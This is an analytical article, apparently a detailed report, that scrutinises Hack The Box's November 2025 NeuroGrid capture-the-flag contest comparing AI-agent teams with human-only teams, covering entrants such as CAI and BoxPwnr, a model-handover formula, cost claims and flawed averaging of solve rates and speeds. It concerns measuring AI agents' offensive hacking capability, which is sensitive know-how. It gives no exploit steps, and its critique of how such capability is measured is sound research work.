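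The MCP requirement covered only how agents submitted flags, so a skilled player could in principle have found a flag by hand and asked the agent to submit it. There is no evidence that anyone did. This would have made the agents look better than they were, while secret use of chatbots in the human-only contest would have made unaided people look better than they were. These errors would shift the measured gap in opposite directions, and nobody has published the data needed to tell which was larger.

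Hack The Box also reports no common model or spending limit for the AI contest. Teams could use any models they could afford and run many copies at once. 0ca started with six machines working in parallel on a free model and later regretted being so cautious.

The prizes may have attracted people who were already building agents. According to 0ca, the top three teams shared $50,000 in AI credits, which are most useful to someone with an agent to run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the $50,000 the top prize and write that CAI won it. The winner probably received only a share, because 0ca's account is more specific and 0ca finished fifth, with no prize to advertise. Hack The Box's report does not list prizes for either contest.

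| | AI contest | Human-only contest |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 36, with 45 flags | The same 36 |
| Clock | 72 hours (Hack The Box) or 78 (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | 72 hours |
| Registered teams | 156 | 1,337 |
| Active teams | 120 | 958 |
| Prizes | $50,000 in AI credits for the top three (0ca) | Unknown |
| Interface | MCP for containers and flags | Website |
| Team size | Unpublished; 0ca entered alone | Unpublished; diemoeve entered alone |
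| Use of AI | Required, with no reported limit on models or spending | Presumably banned; enforcement unknown |
| Supervision | From light monitoring to close direction of the agent | People did the work themselves, with ordinary software |

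## How three AI-agent entrants fared in November 2025

The AI contest had no reported limits on models or spending, and entrants gave their agents very different amounts of help. Alias Robotics won with CAI, 0ca came fifth with BoxPwnr, and a third entrant spent days on setup and captured nothing.

### CAI's winning run

CAI captured 41 of the 45 flags and scored 33,917 points, 1,925 more than the second-place team. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that it solved 15 challenges in the first hour. By hour six it had 20,842 points and had taken a lead it never lost. It must have been behind at least one team shortly before then, so their statement that CAI dominated from the first hour to the last can't be quite right.

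Such a fast start probably means several copies of the agent were working at once. At the Dragos contest three weeks earlier, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran one or more agents at a time, either with a shared context or separately. They don't say how many they ran at NeuroGrid.

Between the two events, Alias Robotics entered CAI in UWSP Pointer Overflow, a 64-day contest. CAI joined on day 51 and ran for about 24 hours in total. It solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours and only 14 more after that, finishing 21st of 635 teams. The developers concluded that the agent needed more endurance, so they improved its recovery from errors, let it save its progress over long sessions, and added a setting for continuous operation.

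Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit these changes with sparing CAI the slowdown that "crippled competitors" at NeuroGrid. They note that CAI averaged 787 points an hour over 43 hours, while two rivals fell to 163 and 245. But CAI's figure covers its whole run, including its very fast start, and the rivals' figures cover only their final 24 hours. Splitting CAI's run at hour six changes the comparison.

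| Agent or team | Early points per hour | Later points per hour |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 3,474 (first 6 hours) | 353 (remaining 37 hours) |
| b570n3 | 1,265 (first 12 hours) | 245 (final 24 hours) |
| BoxPwnr | 834 (first 12 hours) | 163 (final 24 hours) |

CAI's rate fell by about 90% and its rivals' by about 80%. The figures cover different periods, so they don't prove that CAI slowed down more. Any team would slow down, because teams solve the easy challenges first. CAI's advantage was its fast start, which none of its rivals came close to matching.

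Another rival, a team called sebastianralexis, started 15 hours late, scored quickly and stopped after 18.5 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that it crashed just when the remaining challenges were too hard for any single model, but they offer no evidence for this. The owner could instead have run out of money or gone to sleep. Alias Robotics had switched CAI off early in all four of its previous contests, and its paper calls those stops planned pauses.

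CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first write that 0ca took more than 24 hours to reach the same score, but later in the paper they attribute the 24 hours to "human teams" and conclude that CAI was twenty times faster than people. The AI contest had no human-only teams, so the first version must be right, and the twentyfold figure compares CAI with one person's agent that had started out on a free model.

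It needs some care even as a comparison between agents. At the rates in the table, BoxPwnr had about 10,000 points after 12 hours, so it spent at least another 12 hours getting the next 500. It seems to have been hardly running during that time, rather than working at a twentieth of CAI's speed. 0ca may have been asleep or switching to other models.

### How CAI decides when to ask for help

CAI is designed to avoid paying for an expensive model at every step. A cheap base model, alias1, which Alias Robotics offers for security work, handles most steps. When alias1's uncertainty seems high, the harness passes the next few steps to a stronger model from another company, then returns to alias1.

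The first sign of uncertainty is perplexity. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each token it might write next. Perplexity measures how low those probabilities were, on average, for the tokens the model actually wrote:

P = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. A model that was certain of every token has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gave every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. In the session that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use as an example, the average was 1.21, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 83% per token. They convert perplexity to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of V, the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary:

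Hₚ = log P / log V

The other sign is the model's own estimate, c, of how confident it is in its solution to the whole task. The authors turn this into an uncertainty score with the standard formula for entropy:

H꜀ = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

This is highest when the model puts its confidence at 50%, and it falls to zero as the estimate approaches either 0% or 100%. A weighted harmonic mean then combines the two scores, typically with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3:

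E = 1 / (α/Hₚ + β/H꜀)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so E is high only if both scores are fairly high. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give the sensible rule, which is to bring in the stronger model when E rises above a threshold, τ. But in the preceding paragraph they write that support models step in only when both uncertainty measures are low, and the caption to their example has the handover happening when E is below τ. They must mean the first rule, because the handover in the example follows a spike in perplexity, which pushes E up. The contrary statements are most likely slips, since they would have the system bring in the stronger model for easy steps instead of hard ones.

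A bigger problem is that H꜀ doesn't distinguish confidence of success from confidence of failure. A 10% confidence estimate from alias1 produces the same score as a 90% estimate. As the estimate approaches zero, so does E. Going by the printed formula, the harness would therefore never call the stronger model to help CAI when alias1's estimate indicated near-certain failure.

Less extreme self-assessments barely affect E. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and perplexity at its average of 1.21, E rises by about 1% if the model's confidence drops from 90% to 50% (taking logarithms to base 2 for H꜀). If perplexity rises from 1.21 to 3 instead, E becomes more than five times as large. In practice, the formula is close to a rule of calling for help when perplexity is high.

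The software may well differ from the formula in the paper. More importantly, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't report how often CAI switched models at NeuroGrid or which models it switched to, so nobody outside the company can tell how much alias1 contributed to the win.

Other tests from the same company suggest that alias1 is a decent but not outstanding model. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes 20-minute attack/defence matches on ten machines. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two machines, lost on four and tied on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, lost on two and tied on five. The samples are small and the format differs from NeuroGrid's, but the results give no reason to think that alias1 alone would have beaten 119 other active teams, many of which presumably had access to models at least as good. The harness, the number of copies running and the borrowed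 models probably all mattered.

### The $119 figure

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claim that this design cuts the cost of a billion tokens, roughly a month's work for one agent, from $5,940 to $119. The $5,940 is for using Claude Opus 4.5 for everything, and the $119 is for using alias1 with Opus 4.5 as a support model that takes over for two steps at a time. They say the cheaper arrangement solved about as many challenges in competition as other leading models.

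NeuroGrid can't have shown that, at least not with the public version of Opus 4.5. Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new flagship Claude Opus 4.5 model* (2025). According to Hack The Box's dates, the competition had closed the day before. Even a 78-hour contest that began late on 20 November would have ended by early morning on the 24th, and CAI had led since hour six. The other four contests in the paper had also ended by then.

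Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues may have had early access to Claude Opus 4.5, as customers quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* did, but they don't say so. More likely, CAI used other support models at NeuroGrid, and they calculated the savings afterwards with the newest prices, in a table they describe as "projections".

The cost projections are weakly supported. When the support model takes over for 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps at a time, the projected cost is exactly 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the full price, which is the result if CAI calls the support model once in every 100 steps. With five calls in every 100 steps, the $119 projection would become $594. The true rate depends on how often alias1 gets stuck, which probably happens much more often on hard challenges.

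The full price of $5,940 is also a little high. The paper assumes an average of 13,953 tokens read and 125 written at each step. At Anthropic's prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a billion tokens in those proportions would cost about $5,180, or 13% less.

More importantly, the table leaves out the cost of alias1. Alias Robotics' *CAI Pricing & Plans* lists a subscription with unlimited tokens at €350 a month, about three times the $119. Adding it brings the monthly bill to around $500. That would still be roughly 90% cheaper than Opus 4.5 if the handover rate held, so saving the expensive model for difficult steps may well be sound. The 98% figure, though, is a sales estimate from the company that sells the subscription.

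The paper also criticises Anthropic and Google for publishing hacking results without the token counts and costs needed to judge them. The complaint is fair, but the paper omits the same figures for CAI's run at NeuroGrid.

### BoxPwnr's five phases

0ca's account is much easier to check because it comes with a transcript for nearly every solve. 0ca entered alone and used five combinations of harness and model, switching when solves became rare or costs rose.

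| Phase | Harness | Model | Challenges added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoxPwnr | Grok 4.1 Fast (free) | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | BoxPwnr | Gemini 3 Pro (6), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (4) | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | Cursor, with closer human involvement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 26 |
| 5 | Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex | 4 | 30 |

The total of 30 includes a hard forensics challenge in which the agent found four of the five flags. 0ca's lists leave out one challenge, apparently the medium forensics one, which may explain the one missed flag that is otherwise unaccounted for.

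In the first phase, 0ca divided the 36 challenges among six rented machines, each with its own account for the free model. The agent made a respectable start without any spending on models, solving all four coding challenges (including the hard one), two in reversing, and one each in cryptography and secure coding.

The second phase introduced paid models. One was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November, two days before the competition opened, according to TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). Nine of the ten solves in this phase were on challenges labelled easy or very easy. The other was on a hard web challenge, and it is one of the two solves for which 0ca has no transcript.

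In the third phase, 0ca worked with the model more interactively in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. This solved five more challenges but became expensive, so 0ca moved to Claude Code and then, on the last day, to Codex. The four Codex solves are the most impressive of the run because they were all medium or hard challenges left unsolved in earlier phases. They don't show that Codex was the best of the five set-ups, because 0ca had been holding back on the hard challenges and some of the earlier models may never have been seriously tried on them.

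This caution came from experience as well as from limits on money, time and health. According to 0ca's results page, BoxPwnr had completed 92% of Hack The Box's beginner machines but only 2% of its main collection, and had solved 13 of the 40 challenges in Cybench. 0ca didn't expect models to solve hard challenges, though 0ca's profile had predicted that they would be able to solve most CTF challenges by themselves "within the next few years". At NeuroGrid, BoxPwnr and its substitutes captured 84% of the flags.

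If 0ca entered again, 0ca would start every container at the beginning, run as many agents as there are challenges, and use BoxPwnr, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in parallel from the first hour. 0ca would also spend more on the best models for the hard challenges. This is a good plan for winning, but it would make the results even less informative about any one agent, because the score would combine flags found by four different systems.

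BoxPwnr finished only three flags behind CAI. CAI missed four flags, three of them in challenges that no agent solved, so other agents had little room to beat it. 0ca nearly matched a specialised product with one homemade harness, three off-the-shelf ones and some persistence, much as an off-the-shelf coding agent had matched CAI's 19 solves in AI vs Human that March. CAI was much faster, which matters a lot in a contest and probably in an attack too. BoxPwnr also failed a web challenge labelled easy that other agents solved, so a fifth-placed agent could still have unexpected weaknesses.

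### The entrant with no flags

The third entrant spent days on setup and scored nothing, which was a common result. Hack The Box's March 2026 report on the competition, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, implies that 33 of the 120 active AI-agent teams solved nothing. Another 36 registered but never made an attempt. A team still struggling with its setup could be in either group.

Before an agent could score, its owner needed a working harness, access to a model and a connection to Hack The Box's MCP server. CAI and BoxPwnr both had a head start. Engineers had spent about 500 hours on CAI by the time of AI vs Human, the first of the four contests it entered before NeuroGrid. BoxPwnr could already play Hack The Box's CTFs.

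A zero caused by a broken setup is very weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the challenges, but it still lowers the average for AI-agent teams if the team made at least one attempt. Failed setups should be included when estimating what an ordinary security team would get from adopting an agent, since some ordinary teams will fail too. An estimate of how dangerous a working agent is should leave them out, which will make the agents look considerably stronger.

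### How much of the work people did

0ca writes that BoxPwnr took fifth place "without any manual intervention", but the same account includes a phase titled "Human-in-the-Loop". 0ca seems to mean only that no person solved a challenge by hand. 0ca's involvement can be broken down roughly by phase. In the first two phases, which produced 18 of the 30 solves, 0ca launched the agents and chose which model to try next. In the last two, which produced seven, 0ca also encouraged the agents to keep trying when they gave up. The remaining five came from the interactive sessions in Cursor.

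An agent that gives up has in effect judged that more effort isn't worthwhile, and 0ca overruled that judgement by encouraging it to continue. This was an easy decision in a CTF, where every challenge has a solution. On a real network, there may be no weakness to find, so the person would need to know when to let the agent stop.

The interactive sessions are harder to classify. Without those five challenges, BoxPwnr would have had at most 33 flags, although another unassisted attempt might have solved some of the five. 0ca published the sessions for four of them, so readers can judge how much of the thinking came from the person.

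CAI's developers disclose less about human involvement. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had given the agent minor guidance at Dragos. For NeuroGrid, they describe a "minimal-intervention architecture" and argue that the range of challenges CAI solved confirms it. The range can't confirm that, because a person could have given useful hints in every domain. The developers publish no log of what the operators did, so CAI may have run almost fully autonomously, or an expert may have stepped in at the difficult points.

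Hack The Box counts all three entrants as "AI-agent teams", though one was a company that had been developing its agent for months, one was a single person who moved between five set-ups over a long weekend, and one never produced a flag. The published solve rates average over all the teams with that label, so an employer can't use them to work out how much labour an agent would save.

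## Solve rates and speed at each level of skill, as reported in March 2026

Hack The Box published three headline comparisons of how much the two groups solved. The AI-agent teams did better in all three, by a factor that ranges from 1.6 to 3.2 because each comparison counts something different.

| Measure | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active teams with at least one solve | 73.3% | 46% | 1.6 times |
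| Average share of challenges solved, leaving out teams with none | 27% | 16% | 1.7 times ("70%" higher) |
| Solve rate on each challenge among all active teams, averaged as ratios | Not given | Not given | 3.2 times |

### Teams that solved something

Hack The Box's 73.3% figure for AI-agent teams is slightly too high. The count beside it is 87 of 120 teams, which is 72.5%. A rate of 73.3% would require 88 teams, but one team doesn't change any conclusion here. The 46% figure for human teams is correct, based on 441 of 958 teams.

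The median human-only team solved nothing, as 517 of these teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges but solved none, while the median agent team solved at least one. This comparison measures commitment at least as much as ability. About a quarter of the challenges were labelled very easy, so it seems unlikely that more than half of the human-only teams were incapable of solving one in three days. Many of them probably tried briefly and didn't return. Agent teams had to connect an agent to the platform before their first attempt, which would have put off people who were only curious.

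Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average agent team solved 27% of the challenges (about ten) and the average human-only team 16% (about six), so agent teams solved about 70% more. This is probably the most useful of the three comparisons for teams that were seriously playing, though leaving out teams with no solves can distort it. For example, if a strong player solves ten challenges unaided and a weak player solves none, the average among players with a solve is ten. If agents raise their totals to 14 and four, the average falls to nine even though both players improved, because the weak player now counts. If agents helped many NeuroGrid teams that would otherwise have solved nothing, the 70% understates how much they helped. Stronger people choosing the AI contest would inflate the figure.

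According to the report's cover, the 16% is the solve rate of teams that completed at least one challenge. Those 441 teams were nearly half the active field, so Hack The Box's press release of 5 March is wrong to describe the figure as the solve rate of "top human-only teams". An average of six solves would also be very odd for top teams when the best human team solved all 36 challenges.

Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* (2026) repeated the mistake, and SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) also called the AI teams "top". A reader of the press release would think that agent teams in general had beaten the best people by a wide margin. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues make a similar-sounding comparison for the March 2025 AI vs Human contest, with solve rates of 95% for AI teams and 71% for "top human teams", although 19 human teams solved every challenge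 in that contest.

### How Hack The Box arrives at 3.2

The 3.2 figure is the first number on the report's cover and the one that appears most often in later coverage. To calculate it, Hack The Box divided the share of agent teams that solved each challenge by the share of human-only teams that solved it, then averaged those ratios across the challenges. The company calls this method "Mean-of-Ratios".

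Take an invented contest with only two challenges.

| Challenge | AI solve rate | Human solve rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Hard | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Average | 32.5% | 15.5% | 3.5 |

The mean of the two ratios is 3.5, which is the agents' relative advantage on an average challenge. But the average agent team solved only 2.1 times as many challenges as the average human team (32.5% against 15.5%).

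The two methods give different results because they weight the challenges differently. Dividing one average by the other is the same as averaging the ratios with each challenge weighted by its human solve rate, so the easy challenge above gets 30/31 of the weight. In a plain mean of ratios, each of the two challenges gets half. Hack The Box says it chose the plain mean to stop high-participation challenges from dominating the result. That is a fair aim, since very easy challenges would otherwise decide most of the result, but challenges that hardly anyone solved can dominate instead.

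NeuroGrid had at least one challenge that very few human teams solved. According to diemoeve, only three human-only entrants solved the bus-ticketing challenge, which is 0.3% of the 958 active teams. At least one agent team solved it, since 0ca did so with Codex, and a single agent solve would make the agent solve rate 2.7 times the human one. The actual number of agent solves is unpublished, but if it was five, the ratio would be about 13, and this one challenge would contribute 0.37 of the headline figure of 3.2. If one fewer human team had then solved it, the ratio would have been 20 and the headline figure almost 0.2 higher.

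Averaging the ratios also tends to overstate the performance of whichever group is in the numerator. If agents solve one challenge at 40% to the humans' 20%, and another at 20% to the humans' 40%, the two groups are even. But the ratios of AI to human rates are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, so agents appear to be 25% ahead. Dividing human rates by AI rates instead makes humans appear 25% ahead. A geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, would have been a better choice because it gives exactly 1 in both cases.

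There is also some doubt about what went into the average. No agent team solved three of the challenges, so their ratios are zero. The method note suggests that Hack The Box averaged over all 36 challenges, but it doesn't mention the zeros. If the company left them out, putting them back would lower 3.2 to 2.9. (The opposite problem, dividing by a human solve rate of zero, can't have come up, because one human team solved everything.)

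The other two headline comparisons give an estimate of how many more challenges the average active agent team solved than the average active human-only team. Of the active agent teams, 72.5% solved at least one challenge, and those teams solved 27% of the challenges on average. That works out to 19.6% across all active agent teams, or about seven challenges each. Of the human-only teams, 46% solved at least one, and those teams averaged 16%, which works out to 7.4% overall, or a little over two and a half challenges each. The agent teams therefore solved about 2.7 times as many. Hack The Box rounded the 27% and the 16%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.5 to 2.8. The difference from 3.2 is therefore due to the averaging method, not rounding.

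This 2.7 is the better number for most purposes. When Help Net Security wrote in August 2026 that the AI side "solved at 3.2 times the rate", most readers will have taken it to mean 3.2 times as many challenges, which isn't what the figure measures. The 2.7 is the product of two ratios. Agent teams were 1.6 times as likely to solve at least one challenge, and among teams that solved any, agent teams solved 1.7 times as many. Nearly half of the overall advantage therefore comes from whether a team solved anything, which depends on how many casual players entered each contest as well as on what agents can do.

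### Why the advantage narrows towards the top

Hack The Box then repeated the calculation for the higher-ranked teams in each group.

| Skill tier | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 120 | 958 | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 30 | about 240 | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 12 | about 96 | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 6 | about 48 | 1.69 times |

The team numbers for the top three tiers assume that the percentages refer to active teams. Hack The Box says only that it filtered both groups by their overall ranking percentile. If it started from registered teams, the top 5% would be about eight agent teams and 67 human-only ones. Which teams are counted can make a large difference. In AI vs Human, Petrov and Volkov could place the same AI team in the top 5% or the top 13%, depending on whom they counted. The tiers also overlap. "All active teams" includes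 the top 5%, so its figure of 3.2 does not show how beginners performed.

The ratio is based on only six teams, including CAI and 0ca's one-person entry. Each team accounts for 17 percentage points of the solve rate on every challenge, so a single agent crashing on the first night could have changed the ratio noticeably. Reporting it to two decimal places overstates its precision.

Comparing the two groups at the same percentile doesn't match them on skill either. The top quarter of the human field was about 240 teams, more than half of the 441 that solved anything. The top quarter of the agent field was 30 teams, about a third of the 87 that solved anything. The human tiers therefore include weaker scoring teams, because so many human-only teams had no solves. If 400 of those teams never opened a challenge, excluding them would shrink the human top 5% from 48 teams to 28. Those 28 would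 presumably be stronger on average, and the agents' advantage over them would be smaller than 1.69.

A more basic reason not to read much into the narrowing is that scores have a ceiling. No team can solve more than 36 challenges, and no tier's solve rate on a challenge can exceed 100%. If half of the human teams in a tier solve a challenge, the ratio of the agents' solve rate to the humans' can't exceed 2, even if every agent team solves it. On an easy challenge, agents might lead by 40% to 20% in the whole field, but if every team in the top 5% solves it, the ratio there is 1 because the challenge is too easy to tell the two groups apart.

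At the other extreme is a challenge that only top-5% teams solve. If three of the six agent teams and 12 of the 48 human-only teams in that tier solve it, their solve rates are 50% and 25%, a ratio of 2. In the whole field, the rates are 2.5% and about 1.25%, so the ratio is still 2. Because the ratio on such a challenge is the same in every tier, the whole drop from 3.2 to 1.69 must come from challenges that teams outside the top 5% also solved. Those are mostly the easier ones, where the strongest teams' solve rates are close to 100%.

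The gap between agent and human teams in the number of challenges solved was probably wider among the top teams. Across all active teams, it was between four and five challenges. CAI solved 32 and 0ca about 30, so the six best agent teams probably averaged around 30. If they solved 1.69 times as many as the top 5% of human teams, those human teams averaged about 18, or 12 fewer. A mean of ratios tends to be high, but even if the true factor was only 1.4, the human teams would have averaged about 21, or nine fewer.

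Hack The Box explains the narrowing by saying that elite humans "already have the competency", which may be partly true. But the results are weak evidence that agents help strong players less than weak ones, because the same advantage can shrink when measured as a ratio and double when measured as a count.

### The best human team and the best agent team

The best human-only team, which was not allowed to use AI, solved all 36 challenges. The best agent team solved 32, and all 120 agent teams solved 33 between them.

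This is the clearest result in the report because it involves no averaging. It shows that people could solve the whole set in November 2025 and that no agent team could, even with a person in the loop. It is less clear how far the result generalises, because Hack The Box doesn't publish how many human-only teams solved more than 32. If ten did, the best human teams were comfortably ahead of the best agent teams, but if only the winner did, the human lead rests on one exceptional team from a field eight times as large as the agents'.

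Agent teams led on average even in the top 5%, but the best team was human. This is probably because human results were more spread out. The top five agent teams seem to have finished close together, since only three flags separated first from fifth. Results must vary a lot more among 48 human-only teams that average perhaps 20 challenges and include one with 36.

### Speed among the teams that solved a challenge

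The pattern is reversed for speed, with the agents' reported advantage growing towards the top skill levels. Hack The Box gives this advantage as a percentage "faster", which is easy to misread as a percentage reduction in time. A group that is 312% faster works at 4.12 times the speed, so it needs slightly less than a quarter of the time.

| Group | Reported advantage | Relative speed | Agent time where people take 10 hours |
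|---|---|---|---|
| All teams that solved something | 43% faster | 1.43 times | 7.0 hours |
| Top 10% | 186% faster | 2.86 times | 3.5 hours |
| Top 5% | 312% faster | 4.12 times | 2.4 hours |

These figures are based on the median solve time for each challenge among the teams that solved it. The median is the middle value, so one team that took three days doesn't affect it much. Hack The Box doesn't explain how it combined the medians from different challenges into one percentage. If it averaged ratios again, the result would be biased upwards for the same reason as before. In the top 5%, the agents' median for any challenge is based on at most six solve times, and perhaps only one or two for the harder challenges.

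The 43% figure is the least certain of the three, because two other accounts seem to contradict it. In the press release, Hack The Box says that "lower-performing" AI-augmented teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. It doesn't say which teams count as lower-performing or what they were slower than. SecurityBrief US says they were slower than "comparable human-only teams", which is a natural guess. Both figures could still be right if the better agent teams were fast enough to make up for the weaker ones.

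Help Net Security's March article is harder to reconcile with the report. It describes agent teams as "marginally slower on average" across all solving teams, but the report lists them as 43% faster for that same group.

The article may have used a mean and the report a median. For example, if five agent teams solved a challenge in 1, 1, 2, 6 and 20 hours, and five human teams in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, the agents' median would be two hours and the humans' three, making the agents 50% faster. But the agents' mean would be six hours and the humans' four, so by that measure the agents would take 50% longer. Agents that either solve a challenge quickly or take many hours would produce this sort of pattern.

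Hack The Box may also have changed its calculation, though this is a guess. The report advises, "Don't dismiss AI speed based on aggregate totals alone", which would make sense if the aggregate showed the agents level or slightly behind, but is strange advice beside a 43% advantage for them. That line may be left over from an earlier version of the report, as may "marginally slower" and the 12.5% figure. Either way, the overall speed advantage seems to depend on how it is calculated, but in every account the top agent teams were several times faster than the top human teams.

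### What happens when only solvers count

A team that never solves a challenge has no solve time, so it drops out of the speed comparison. This can make the comparison misleading in either direction.

Suppose ten teams try a challenge without agents, and two of them solve it, in two hours and four hours. The median solve time is three hours. With agents, the same two teams finish in one hour and two hours, and six teams that would otherwise have failed finish in 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 hours. No team has done worse and six more have succeeded, but the median solve time has risen to six and a half hours, so the agents appear to have made the teams about half as fast.

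The error can also favour agents. Suppose that agent teams either solve a challenge within an hour or give up. Three of ten agent teams solve it, after 20, 30 and 40 minutes. Three of ten human teams solve it in the same times, and four more solve it after 5, 6, 7 and 8 hours. The median solve time is 30 minutes for agents and five hours for humans. By this measure the agents are ten times as fast, even though the three fastest human teams were just as fast and more than twice as many human teams solved the challenge.

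The comparison of solve times at NeuroGrid was probably biased in both directions. Agent teams were more likely than human teams to solve a typical challenge, so their times include more weak teams that solved it late, which would make agents look slower than they were. That might be why agents' speed advantage across all solving teams is small or, in Help Net Security's version, negative. On the hardest challenges, the bias would make agents look faster. The three that no agent team solved have no agent times, so they can't appear in the comparison, however long the agents spent on them.

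A fairer comparison would measure the share of all active teams that had solved each challenge by set times, such as one hour, six hours and a day. It would include teams that hadn't solved the challenge, so it would reflect both speed and success. Hack The Box must have the data, since it recorded when teams submitted their flags.

### When the clock started

Hack The Box also doesn't say when the clock started for NeuroGrid solve times. It might have been when the contest opened, when a team first opened the challenge, or when the team started the container. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, the company's August 2026 brief on its yearly contests for business teams, offers a clue. It measures solve times in "minutes from event start" and gives a median of 827 minutes, or 13.8 hours, for the 2026 contest. Few teams can have worked on a single challenge for that long, so the number mostly reflects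 when during the event they started it.

If Hack The Box timed NeuroGrid the same way, teams that run several agents at once have a large advantage, and part of their measured speed comes from starting challenges earlier. For example, suppose people each solve six challenges one after another, in different orders, at an hour apiece. Their solves of any one challenge arrive between one and six hours after the start, with a median of about three and a half hours. An agent team that runs six copies at the same pace, one per challenge, finishes all six after one hour, so it would count as 250% faster even though no copy works faster than a person.

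0ca started with six machines, and CAI solved 15 challenges in its first hour, probably with several copies running. A human team can also split up the challenges, but it can't add members on short notice.

The same clock would penalise other agent teams. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that one strong rival joined 15 hours late, so all its solve times would exceed 15 hours, however quickly its agent worked. 0ca didn't use Codex until the last day, so its four solves would count as taking days. An entrant who spent the first night repairing a connection to the platform would also look slow, whereas human-only players had no agent to set up.

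This could help explain why the speed advantage grows so steeply with rank. The best agent teams would mostly be those that were ready when the contest opened and could afford to run many copies. Lower-ranked teams would more often have started late or needed to make repairs. Preparation and a bigger budget would therefore produce the same trend, though Hack The Box may be right to read it as a sign that expertise makes AI faster.

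Starting the clock when a team first opens a challenge would correct for late arrivals, but the clock would still run while people slept or worked on something else, as it did for the human times from Cyber Apocalypse. An agent that begins at once and doesn't sleep would still look faster than it is.

Even in a very short event, solve times depend on whether they are measured from the event's launch or from when each participant starts. For Hack The Box's internal trial, b3rt0ll0 and pzyc0 report that the first perfect score came 45 minutes after launch and that the winner finished in 38 minutes. Presumably this was the same person, who started seven minutes late and whose time is therefore 18% longer when measured from launch. In a three-day contest that people join and leave as they please, the difference could be many times larger.

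### Why 4.1 times the speed is not 4.1 times the output

In the press release, Hack The Box goes further than the report and converts the time saved into extra work, with "up to 4.1x more output" for elite agent teams and 1.4 times as much for agent teams in general. In the headline, it promises a productivity gain of three to four times. Channel Insider reported that AI-assisted teams were actually producing this extra output, and SecurityBrief US reported that they completed up to 1.4 times more tasks.

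NeuroGrid measured output as the number of challenges each team solved before time ran out, so there was no need to infer it from speed. In the top 5%, agent teams solved 1.69 times as many challenges as human-only teams by Hack The Box's own method, well below the speed figure of 4.1. No agent team solved more than 32 challenges, so the best human-only teams would have had to average only eight for the output ratio to reach 4.1. Across all active teams, the speed figure of 1.4 understates the agents' advantage in output, because they solved about 2.7 times as many challenges.

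Hack The Box itself mixes up solve rate and speed in the report. It writes that AI-augmented teams have a 70% higher solve rate "with a floor of 1.4x across all teams", but the 1.4x figure is the speed advantage.

Speed does not predict output, partly because solve times leave out the hours teams spend on challenges they never solve. CAI, for example, had 30 successful exploits in the first eight hours, by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' count, but only 41 flags after 43 hours. At its first-hour pace, it would have finished all 36 challenges within three hours. Instead, it spent most of its time on challenges that yielded little or nothing, and those hours barely affect a median solve time.

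The other reason is that a fast team eventually runs out of challenges it can solve. With several hundred new challenges of the same kind, the best agent teams could have kept solving them after the first day, and their lead in output might well have grown beyond 1.69. How far it would have grown depends on how much of their speed came from running many copies at once and on what those copies cost, and Hack The Box reports neither.

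## Results by difficulty and domain, and the three challenges no agent solved

Hack The Box reports that the agents' advantage over people was largest on challenges labelled medium, smaller on hard ones, and about three times as large in secure coding as in forensics. The company attributes the agents' limits to a lack of creativity, which it calls "a human stronghold". The figures for each difficulty and domain average only four to ten challenges, so a few solves can decide the result.

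### From very easy to hard

| Label | Challenges | AI solve rate | Human solve rate | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 9 | 42.6% | 19.1% | 2.40 times |
| Easy | 9 | 20.1% | 5.9% | About 3.4 times (calculated) |
| Medium | 10 | About 8%, medium and hard together (calculated) | About 2%, medium and hard together (calculated) | 3.89 times |
| Hard | 8 | See medium | See medium | 2.97 times |

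The last column is a mean of ratios, so the 2.40 for very easy challenges differs slightly from 2.23, the ratio of 42.6% to 19.1%. The figure for easy challenges is the value that makes the four levels average to the headline 3.2.

The number of challenges at each level comes from 0ca's list, which has 35 of the 36. The missing one is almost certainly a medium forensics challenge, because every other domain has four challenges on the list and forensics has only a very easy, an easy and a hard one.

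The solve rates for medium and hard challenges are estimated from the overall averages of 19.6% for active agent teams and 7.4% for active human-only teams. Most of those solves were on the 18 easier challenges. The remaining solves imply that roughly nine of the 120 agent teams and 22 of the 958 human-only teams solved a typical medium or hard challenge.

The agents' relative advantage rises between very easy and easy challenges because human solve rates fall by a larger proportion than the agents' do. The agents' lead in percentage points shrinks as difficulty rises, from 23.5 on very easy challenges to 14.2 on easy ones and five or six on the rest. Agents therefore added the most solves on very easy challenges, although Hack The Box puts the peak of their advantage at medium difficulty.

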